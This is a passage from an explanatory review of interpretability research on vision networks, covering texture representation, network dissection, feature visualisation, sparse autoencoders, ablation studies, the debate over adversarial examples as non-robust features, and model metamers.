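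excess = (α_last − α_output)/α_last − (average loss under random projection),

where α is the correlation. For CLIP the excess stayed within about 0.035 of zero in every band, so the learned step loses no more frequency information than a random one.

DINOv2 lost about 10% to 22% in each band, with the largest losses at low to middle frequencies. Because its last step keeps the number of values the same, the researchers used random rotations as the baseline. A rotation doesn't change the predictions of this kind of readout, so the expected loss is zero and the excess loss equals the raw loss. The comparison is between an average over all patches and a single summary vector, so the loss reflects what information is in that vector.

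The larger decline, of 17% to 27% between the middle and last layers, also occurs without any reduction in the number of values, so fewer dimensions cannot explain it. The later layers have evidently rearranged the information so that a weighted sum recovers less of it, though a more complex readout might recover more.

### Textures as people describe them

De Paolis and colleagues asked whether the texture information in CNNs matches the distinctions that people make. They used 5,640 photographs that annotators had sorted into 47 classes with names such as "blotchy", "striped" and "woven". They tested 12 ImageNet CNNs at five depths each. At each depth they described a photograph by its Gram matrix,

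G_ij = Σ_m F_im · F_jm,

where F_im is the activation of unit i at position m. An entry is large when two units tend to be active in the same places, wherever those places are. In the bar picture, channels A and B are each active at one position and never together, so the matrix has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A bar half as wide gives exactly the same matrix. Texture synthesis and style transfer, which produced the scrambled and cue-conflict images of earlier sections, rely on the same kind of statistic.

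A program then grouped the photographs into 47 clusters with similar matrices, without access to the class names. The researchers measured the agreement between clusters and classes as mutual information, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Perfect agreement would give log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits. The best network reached about 2.7 bits, roughly the information gained by narrowing 47 equally likely classes down to seven.

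This gap may overstate the difference between networks and people. Annotators could give a photograph more than one description, such as woven and striped, so even a person sorting the photographs into 47 piles would not reproduce the classes exactly. The experiment did not test people on this task. Clustering is also a crude way to extract information from the matrices, and a classifier trained on them could probably recover more. Still, the result agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that people often fail to name the textures in cue-conflict images.

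De Paolis and colleagues also compared each network's best score with Brain-Score, a set of tests of how well a network predicts brain activity and human behaviour in object recognition. All seven correlations were slightly negative, from −0.03 to −0.26, and none was statistically significant. They conclude that texture perception involves mechanisms that object-recognition CNNs do not capture. The sample is too small to establish that the two measures are unrelated. With 12 networks, only a correlation stronger than about 0.58 would be significant, and ten of the 12 belong to three families.

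### Edges, then textures, then objects?

The textbook account is right about the first layer, which consisted mostly of oriented filters and colour contrasts in every vision model that Olah's team had examined.

Convolutional networks represent texture in both early and deep layers, rather than in a separate stage between edges and objects. InceptionV1 develops simple textures in the same layer as lines, corners and tiny curves, and two layers later it has detectors for fur, spirals and eyes. In most of the networks that de Paolis and colleagues tested, agreement with the human texture classes was highest at the deepest layer they examined. In AlexNet, it rose quickly and then levelled off. Some of the late rise may come from object recognition, since photographs of scaly surfaces often show fish or reptiles.

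Object detectors tend to appear in later layers, but there is no clear point where they start. Crude head detectors appear in the fifth layer, alongside simple colour detectors. One unit in the sixth layer looked like a curve detector with odd secondary responses until Cammarata and colleagues found that it responded to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle. They concluded that whether to call it a curve detector or an object detector was a matter of judgement.

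The most consistent change with depth is that combinations of features become larger and more complex. Edges join into lines and lines into curves, while textures develop in parallel and sometimes help define shapes. Gradually widening receptive fields seem to matter for this. Doshi (2025) trained ImageNet CNNs further to detect contours, and found that only networks whose receptive fields grew progressively from layer to layer linked separate edge elements into a contour much as people do.

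The evidence from individual units is much thinner for the later layers. The families used to group units are ad hoc, and Olah and colleagues had little confidence in some of them. In 2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. If the early layers are the first five, the team understood about a quarter of the units in the later layers, where the object detectors should be.

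## Do units and directions correspond to human concepts?

Cammarata and colleagues sorted hundreds of image crops by hand to study one curve detector, a method too slow for a network with thousands of units. Other researchers have named units automatically or asked many people to judge what the units respond to.

Calling a unit a "dog detector" implies three claims, and any one can be false while the others are true. Strong responses should occur only where there is a dog (selectivity). Weak responses, which are much more common, should also have something to do with dogs (coverage). Removing the unit should make the network worse at recognising dogs or things that usually accompany them (causal effect). If only the first claim is true, the label describes a few images but does not explain what the unit does in the network. For Cammarata's curve detectors, the first claim is more clearly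 true than the second.

### Matching units to labelled regions

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the naming of units. It combined several photograph collections whose labels cover 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark exact regions of pixels.

For each unit, the program records the activation at every position in every photograph and finds the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed. It enlarges the unit's map to the size of the photograph and marks all pixels above the threshold. It then compares the marked region M with the region L that carries a given label, using a ratio called intersection over union:

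IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.

The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions and the denominator is the number in at least one, each summed over the photographs. The unit receives the label with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

Suppose the photographs contain 10,000 pixels in total, so that the program marks 50 of them for some unit:

| Concept | Pixels with this label | Marked pixels among them | IoU |
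|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 200 | 40 | 40/210 = 0.19 |
| Fur | 600 | 48 | 48/602 = 0.08 |
| Grass | 1,000 | 2 | 2/1,048 = 0.002 |

The unit is labeled a dog detector, although more of its strong responses fall on fur. Fur scores lower because most of the fur in the photographs does not activate the unit strongly.

The threshold of 0.04 is lenient. In this example, 10 marked pixels on dogs would be enough for the label "dog", even if the other 40 were elsewhere. The threshold also excludes very common concepts, because a label that covers more than 1,250 of the 10,000 pixels cannot reach 0.04 even if all 50 marked pixels lie inside it. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of labelled units but not the ranking of the networks. The method also ignores the weakest 99.5% of activations, so it provides almost no evidence about coverage.

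Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, used human raters to check a program's labels for units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. Raters described each unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most, and other raters decided whether the description was valid. For units with a valid description, a third group voted on both the human description and the program's label without knowing which was which.

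| Layer | Units with a valid human description | Most common types | Votes for the human description | Votes for the program's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | Colour 36, texture 19 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | Texture 53, colour 45 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | Object 109, texture 64 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | Object 127, texture 72 | 82% | 59% |
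| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | Object 114, texture 23 | 91% | 71% |

If units without a valid description count as failures, the program found an acceptable label for roughly 22% of units in the first layer and 54% in the last. The first-layer figure is low partly because the vocabulary has few words for simple patterns. The raters saw only the strongest responses, so their votes also measure only selectivity.

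Zhou and colleagues counted how many different concepts the units in each network's last convolutional layer matched. ResNet-152 matched the most, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This ranking favours networks with wide layers, and VGG-16 matched the most concepts relative to its number of units. Networks trained on scenes matched more concepts than those trained on ImageNet, perhaps because recognising a scene requires recognising several objects.

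In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a later version of the method to a VGG-16 trained on scenes. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 93 concepts, including 51 kinds of object. One unit matched aeroplanes, although the training data had no such label. Its IoU was only 0.09, but a threshold on its activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other 998 with 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups).

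That figure shows that the unit responds more to aeroplanes than to most other things, but most of its responses may still be to other things, because aeroplanes are rare in ImageNet. If the threshold classified 85.6% of aeroplane images and 85.6% of other images correctly, only about one in 85 of the images above it would belong to an aeroplane class. A higher threshold would exclude more of the other images but also miss more aeroplanes.

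A unit can also respond to a different property of the images than the one its label describes. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on scenes. In the last convolutional layer, 139 of the 256 units kept their label. Of the 117 that changed, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with similar colours and only 13 to a similar type of object. One unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and it may have responded partly to white, shaggy surfaces all along.

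### Rotating the axes

If a layer's activations represent concepts such as dogs and grass, almost any weighted combination of its units might happen to match some concept, and naming individual units would then be arbitrary. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with 256 random combinations of them.

They used a rotation, which preserves all the information. In the bar picture of the first section, one could replace channels A and B with the combinations (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2. A later layer can undo this by adding and subtracting again. In general, if f(x) is the layer's output, Q the rotation and g the rest of the network, then

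g(Qᵀ · Qf(x)) = g(f(x)),

because Qᵀ reverses Q. The rotated network therefore gives exactly the same answers as the original.

The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original one. Partial rotations reduced the number less. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the layers above the rotated one from scratch, without adding a step to reverse the rotation. The network reached 51.7% accuracy on scenes, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without a rotation.

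Units are therefore more meaningful than random directions, at least by this measure, and a network's accuracy does not depend on having meaningful units. A fifth of the concepts survived the rotation, which gives a rough idea of how many labels the method produces by chance. But a comparison with random directions doesn't show that units are the most meaningful directions. In the bar picture, the direction A + B has as clear a meaning as the unit A.

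### Pictures made to activate a unit

Feature visualisation, which Olah's team used to study InceptionV1, needs no list of concepts. Each step changes the image x according to the gradient of the unit's activation a(x):

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x,

where η is the size of the step.

The resulting picture depends on what the program maximises. Suppose it maximises the average of channel A's rectified map over an eight-pixel row. The best row is 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0, which has four white-to-black edges and an average of 4/7, compared with 1/7 for the bar. The visualisation would show fine stripes, although on most pictures the unit detects single edges. In a deep network, plain maximisation tends to produce patterns that look like noise. Programs therefore shift and turn the image at random between steps, which makes the pictures easier to recognise but means that their appearance also depends on these changes.

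Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthetic pictures from feature visualisation help people predict what a unit does. Ten participants saw some reference images that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and others that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic pictures or ordinary photographs.

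Participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they were close to chance (50%). If participants either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 64% of trials with synthetic references and 84% with photographs. They were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the result and showed no significant difference between experts and lay participants. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

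Visualisations therefore contain information about a unit, but less than the photographs found by a simple search through a collection. The task somewhat favours photographs, because people can match them to similar photographs without knowing what the unit detects. The task is also easy by design, since the new photographs came from the two extremes of the unit's range.

### Are the units of larger models clearer?

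Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the experiment with nine models, 767 units and more than 1,900 people. Interpretability could be expected to improve with scale because larger networks have more units, so each unit need not serve as many purposes, and because models trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

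The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. Thirty people judged each unit. With photographs as references, they were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not significant. No model had clearer units than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, scored lower.

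This does not contradict the ranking from network dissection, because a wide layer can match more concepts in total even if its average unit is no clearer than a narrow layer's.

People did significantly better with synthetic visualisations of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with those of an ordinary one. Adversarial training may help because it leaves fewer directions in which tiny, meaningless changes raise an activation, so maximising the activation requires visible changes to the image. Photographs still helped people more than either set of visualisations.

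The 80% score applies only to extreme responses. Accuracy fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues chose test photographs with less extreme activations. This is the most direct human evidence on coverage, and it suggests that even when people can recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly, they understand much less about its ordinary behaviour.

Visualisations can also be wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Geirhos, who had led the cue-conflict study, and others showed that feature visualisations can mislead and are not guaranteed to be reliable. To see why, suppose someone adds a second input to a dog unit, and this input stays at zero unless an image contains more fine checkerboard detail than any photograph does. The unit responds to every photograph as before. But the random noise from which the maximisation starts may already exceed that limit, and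 the program will then produce a checkerboard instead of a dog. Photographs that activate the unit would not reveal the added input, but they would correctly show how the unit behaves on photographs.

### Several features in one unit

Some units, called polysemantic, respond strongly to things that have little in common. In Bau and colleagues' 2017 study, one GoogLeNet unit responds to horses and dogs, and another responds to white oval objects and jets. Network dissection keeps only the best label for each unit, which hides the unit's other responses.

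A common explanation is superposition: a layer represents more features than it has units, by giving each feature a direction that overlaps with others. Consider a layer with two units and three features. A cat produces the activations (1, 0), a car (0, 1) and a horse (0.7, 0.7). Each unit responds to two kinds of object, so neither has a good name. A later layer can still separate the three with rectified combinations of the units:

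| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat: unit 1 − unit 2 | Car: unit 2 − unit 1 | Horse: unit 1 + unit 2 − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Horse | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows the drawback of sharing units. When a cat and a car appear together, the layer's activations look like a very strong response to a horse. Sharing units does the network little harm if cats and cars rarely appear together.

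Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tested whether directions are easier to interpret than units. They studied an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They used k-means clustering to group images with similar activations, and took the centre of each group as a direction. They then scored each unit and direction by how similar the five images that activated it most were to one another. They measured similarity by comparing the images' activations in another CNN.

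The cluster directions scored higher than both the units and the directions from a sparse autoencoder, a method described in the next part. Adding two units together usually made the result less clear, but some pairs were clearer than either unit alone. In a simulation of Borowski's task, where the similarity measure replaced the participants, the cluster directions again did better than the units, even when the test images had less extreme activations.

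The similarity measure only roughly approximates human judgments. Klindt and colleagues compared it with the human answers from Zimmermann's study, using a scale on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was at most 0.71 and was lower in later layers, where the most interesting concepts should be.

The comparison may also favour clusters. The five images nearest to the centre of a cluster have similar activations across all 256 units, so they are likely to look alike, whereas the five images that activate one unit most need only share a high value on that unit. Clusters were already clearer than units in an untrained network, so training did not create the gap, although it shifted what the images shared from colours towards object classes. The comparison is good evidence that individual units are not the clearest way to describe a layer, but weaker evidence that the network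 computes with the directions that clustering finds.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. In its basic form it computes

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂z + b₂,

where ReLU is rectification, z holds the strength of each direction and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training minimises

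‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|z_k|.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises activity, so most entries of z are zero for any one image. The entries of z are the autoencoder's features, and they usually far outnumber the units in the layer.

In the example above, an autoencoder could learn the directions for cat, car and horse and use one of them for each single-object image. But it can reconstruct the activations (1, 1) either as a cat plus a car, with a total strength of 2, or as a horse, with a strength of about 1.4. The penalty is lower for the horse, so the autoencoder can represent an image of a cat in a car as a horse.

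Gorton used sparse autoencoders to recover curve features from InceptionV1. Gaps among the known curve detectors had already shown which orientations were missing, so these features are stronger evidence that units and directions correspond to human concepts than features labelled only after they were found.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, compared autoencoder features with random directions. They used the tree of categories behind ImageNet, in which, for example, the grey whale and the killer whale both belong to the whales. For each feature, they found the smallest branch containing all the classes that activated it. Coverage is the share of the classes in that branch that activate the feature. A feature that responds to both whales and nothing else has a coverage of 1.

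In DINOv2, a transformer, 479 of 491,520 autoencoder features (about one in a thousand) had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the model's 61,440 original units. Part of the autoencoder's advantage may come from sparsity, because a feature that is active for only a few classes is more likely to match a small branch exactly. The measure also misses good features that do not follow the tree, such as those for a colour or a texture.

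Olson and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the output of a ResNet and used the autoencoders' features to classify images. Accuracy fell from 80.1% with the original activations to 78.3% on ImageNet, and from 28.8% to 25.4% on sketches. When they used DINOv2 instead of the ResNet, accuracy rose slightly on both. They suggest that the ResNet's activations are too specific to ImageNet, the only data the ResNet was trained on. The autoencoder lost information that the ResNet's activations contained, so its features cannot fully describe that layer.

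The newest work on the quality of these features covers only transformers. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to explain each feature from captions of the image patches that activated it. A language model then predicted the feature's activation on patches of other images, half of them chosen at random. The feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and true activations. The researchers also checked the method in a user study. The usual measures, such as sparsity and accurate reconstruction, did not correlate with this score or with one another, so a sparse feature is not necessarily one that people can understand.

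### From responses to causes

None of these scores shows that a network uses the named feature. To test whether a CNN does, Bau and colleagues (2020) set units of their VGG-16 to zero and measured how well the network could still tell each kind of scene from all the others. Accuracy on ski resorts fell most when they removed any one of four units, which detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

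| Units kept in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort against all other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other scenes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average. The units were ranked using training images and accuracy was measured on new ones, so the result is not due to picking units that happened to matter for the test set.

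The experiment also helps settle an earlier dispute. Another group had removed units one at a time and concluded that the units most selective for a single class might matter little or even do harm. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that such units are crucial for recognising particular classes. Both findings can be true, because failing to recognise one class out of 365 hardly changes average accuracy.

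But the evidence that the labels are accurate is less direct than the evidence that the units matter. Bau and colleagues chose units by how much damage removing them caused, and looked at the labels afterwards. A stricter test of a label such as "snow" would be whether removing all the snow units harms recognition of snowy scenes more than removing equally active units with other labels. Setting a unit to zero also removes its responses to things its label doesn't cover, including weak responses.

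A feature can be most active on one part of an image because of something in another part. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found this in CLIP, a transformer. One feature, which they named "despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but when they traced the activation back to the pixels, they found that spilled pills elsewhere in the picture caused it. Adding patches to a blank picture in order of traced importance restored feature activations faster than adding the most active patches first. They also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Mismatches between where a feature was most active and what caused the activation were rare in early layers and reached about 14% in layer 22.

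Network dissection assumes that a unit is active at the position of the concept it represents. In a CNN's later layers, whose receptive fields can cover the whole image, a unit can be active somewhere else. This may be less common in CNNs than in models with attention, which can move information across the whole image in one step.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, changed the strength of a feature in a transformer and used a decoder to turn the altered activations back into an image. If h is the activation of a patch, z_k the strength of feature k and w_k its direction, the altered activation is

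h′ = h + (γ − 1) · z_k · w_k.

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and a γ above 1 strengthens it. When two features respond to the same patch of a bird's plumage, changing one may affect whether a pattern is present, while changing the other may affect how dense it is.

To measure whether this helps, they asked a language model, not people, which of two new images would activate a feature more. For bird photographs and DINOv3, it was right 66.3% of the time when it saw only images that strongly activated the feature. Adding images with low activations raised its accuracy to 73.0%, and adding the reconstructions as well raised it to 74.8%. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 74.7%, 76.9% and 76.2%, so the reconstructions did not help. The larger and more consistent gain came from showing where a feature is absent, which the usual galleries of strongest examples leave out.

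## Do networks use features that people cannot recognise?

The methods in the previous section can find only features that somebody recognises, because a person has to name a unit or judge what its images have in common. A network might also rely on patterns that predict the class well but look like noise to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that ordinary networks do this, and that adversarial perturbations can work by changing such patterns.

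### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation δ for every image:

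E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can make this second average negative, so that the feature points to the wrong class.

For example, suppose a program describes cats (+1) and dogs (−1) only by the strengths of a coarse and a fine grating, and an attacker may add a perturbation with a norm of 0.5.

| | Coarse grating | Fine grating |
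|---|---|---|
| Average strength, cats and dogs | 1 and −1 | 0.2 and −0.2 |
| Standard deviation within each class | 1 | 0.1 |
| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.35 | −1.34 |

The fine grating is the better clue because the two classes overlap less on it, but it is so faint that the attacker can easily reverse it. Ordinary training does not account for how easily a clue can be reversed. The best linear classifier weights each clue by its average divided by its variance, which gives the fine grating a weight of 20 and the other clue a weight of 1. It classifies 98.7% of the unaltered images correctly, but only 1.3% of the attacked ones.

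The definition doesn't mention frequency, so any faint pattern that predicts the label would qualify, not only a fine grating.

### Rebuilding the training images

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues made two new versions of the CIFAR-10 training set, one using an adversarially trained network and the other using an ordinary one. For each training image x, they started from a randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels until its activations in the network's last hidden layer matched those of x. They gave the new image the label of x, then trained an ordinary network on each version of the training set.

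| Training | Unaltered test images | Attacks with norm 0.25 | Attacks with norm 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images matched to the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images matched to the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The third row shows that changing the images can produce some robustness without changing the training method. The images behind the fourth row mostly look like the random pictures they started from, so their visible content has little to do with their labels. A network trained on them still classified 88% of ordinary photographs correctly.

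### Learning from wrong labels

In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image and used PGD to alter the image until an ordinary ResNet-50 assigned it to that class. On CIFAR-10 they limited the norm of the change to 0.5, or about 2.3/255 per pixel value. They then labelled the altered image with the target class, so that, for example, a dog that looked unaltered to a person was labelled "cat".

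The researchers chose the target classes either at random or by a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one on the list. They trained new networks on the altered images and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. They repeated the experiment on a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
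| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

On CIFAR-10, guessing would score 10%. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 original classes in the subset are dogs. If each original class has the same number of test images, always answering "dog" would score 58%. But a network trained under the fixed rule could not have learned to always answer "dog" from the label counts, because its dog pictures had a different label.

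The fixed rule is necessary because robust features can leak into the set with random targets. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, illustrate this with a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the label. But if the attack moves the feature by 0.1 towards the target, images labelled "cat" have values of 1.1 (cats) and −0.9 (dogs), an average of 0.1. Images labelled "dog" average −0.1. From this small difference, a classifier can learn to give the feature a positive weight, and that is enough to classify clean images using a feature people can see.

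Under the fixed rule, every cat has the label "dog" and a value of 0.9, and every dog has the label "cat" and a value of −0.9. A classifier that used this feature would learn to associate positive values with "dog" and negative values with "cat", so it would get every clean image wrong. A classifier that succeeds on clean images must therefore be using features that the attack did reverse.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured the leakage by training a linear classifier on ten features that Goh could prove were robust. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after training with random targets, but only 6.8%, which is below chance, after training under the fixed rule. The 23.5% is a lower bound, because more complex robust features could leak more. Goh compares it with an accuracy of 88%, which matches the result for the ImageNet subset. The CIFAR-10 result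 is 63.3%, so leakage could explain a larger share of it than he suggests.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks trained under the fixed rule on clean images with the shifted labels. The network in the main experiment matched the shifted label for 16.2% of images and the correct label for 43.7%, so it relied on the invisible changes more often than on the visible objects. When an adversarially trained network supplied the perturbations instead, the new network matched the shifted label for 65.5% of images and the correct label for 5.8%. It therefore learned almost nothing about the correct classes from perturbations that did not exploit non-robust features.

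If different networks learn the same non-robust features, an attack designed for one should often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule data. Attacks designed for the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from this data.

### Features, bugs and copied networks

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these claims. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report that two initially sceptical researchers independently reproduced the relabelling experiment and that no attempt to replicate the results failed. Researchers disagreed about what the results mean.

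Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial perturbations that contain nothing useful. His algorithm looked for changes that made one network choose the target class while ten other networks kept the correct one. It minimised

L(f, x, t) + average of L(f_i, x, y),

where L is the error, f the attacked network, f_i the other networks, t the target class and y the correct class. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255:

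| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Trained on altered images: correct labels | Trained on altered images: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Some adversarial perturbations thus exploit a flaw in one particular network, and a new network learns nothing useful from them. The PGD row also qualifies the original result, because the new network learned something from the invisible changes but followed the visible objects more often. With a limit on the norm instead, it followed the invisible changes more often (33.2% correct labels, 27.3% shifted). Whether a network relies more on non-robust features or visible ones in this experiment depends on the attack.

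Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile clue. He trained an 18-layer ResNet to separate nearly all-black from nearly all-white images, with 10% of the labels wrong. Pixel values ran from about −1 to 1, and a robust classifier would withstand changes of 0.9. The network memorised the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 then flipped its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

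Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing the flaws in a network will not be enough to make it robust. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations fit their account of transfer, because these perturbations do not fool other networks and other networks learn nothing from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and uses "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that exploit blind spots in one network's weights without adding or removing features of the data.

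Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is too broad. For example, a robust feature can be combined with a term that is zero on every photograph but becomes very large after a slight change that no photograph contains. The new feature is useful and non-robust, but it contains no information that the robust one lacks. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes similar "contaminated" features, which mix a robust useful part with a fragile useless one. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows these, but point out that such features cannot explain the fixed-rule result, because the attack would reverse only the useless part and the new network would learn the useful part with the wrong label. The experiment is therefore better evidence for invisible useful features than the definition alone would suggest.

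In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, had it label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. He concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, so training on them partly copies that network.

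Engstrom and colleagues agree that copying takes place but say that the new network copies features. For example, if the first network labels a horse on grass "frog", the new one can learn that green backgrounds suggest frogs, which is often true. That clue is visible, so Wallace's experiment shows that learning from wrong labels is not in itself evidence that networks use invisible features. The evidence for them comes from the fixed rule, which makes the visible objects misleading.

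### Are the features useful for other kinds of training?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help with more than one kind of training. They rebuilt images from robust or non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained networks on them in four ways: predicting labels, recognising different views of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then used a linear classifier on each network's activations to measure how much the network had learned about the classes.

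Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with ordinary images, and reported the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust features. The non-robust features worked well only when training used labels. Attacks designed for one kind of training also rarely fooled networks trained in another way. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

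The result limits the original claim but does not refute it. Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness as correlation with the label, and a method that does not use labels is unlikely to pick out a faint pattern that predicts them. The rebuilt images may also favour training with labels, because their features came from networks trained that way.

Li and colleagues also doubt that the robust features are robust. Networks that learned from them without labels were largely not robust. Even networks trained with labels had limited robustness to AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, under a limit on the largest change to any pixel. Ilyas and colleagues had tested up to 2,500 steps of PGD, but they limited the norm of the whole change.

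### Images that match inside the network

Adversarial perturbations reveal what a network responds to and people do not, but a network can also ignore differences that are obvious to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences using model metamers, images that differ from a photograph but produce nearly the same activations at one stage of a network.

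The rows of the bar picture from the first section are 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1, and the rectified output of the kernel [1, −1] is 0 1 0 0 0 0 0. A picture with rows 0 1 0 0.2 0.4 0.6 0.8 1 is a metamer of the bar picture, although it has a gradual ramp instead of a bar. It gives exactly the same output, so no later layer can distinguish the two pictures.

To find metamers in deep networks, Feather and colleagues started from random noise and changed the pixels to reduce

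‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A holds the photograph's activations at the chosen stage and A′ those of the new image. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched far better than those of random pairs of photographs and the network gave it the same label as the original.

They made metamers of 400 ImageNet photographs. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 categories. In a pilot study, people recognised 89% of ordinary photographs in this task. Guessing would give 6%.

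For most networks, metamers from the early stages looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition then fell from stage to stage. In all ten standard networks that Feather and colleagues tested first, it was close to chance at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified them as reliably as the photographs. Several changes to training or design made little difference at the end of the network:

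| Network | Metamers from late stages |
|---|---|
| Trained on larger photo collections | Near chance |
| Trained without labels | Approaching chance |
| Trained on stylised images, to reduce texture bias | No better than with ordinary photographs |
| Smoothing added before subsampling | Clearly better at middle stages, little better at the last |
| Adversarially trained | Clearly better, but below ordinary photographs |

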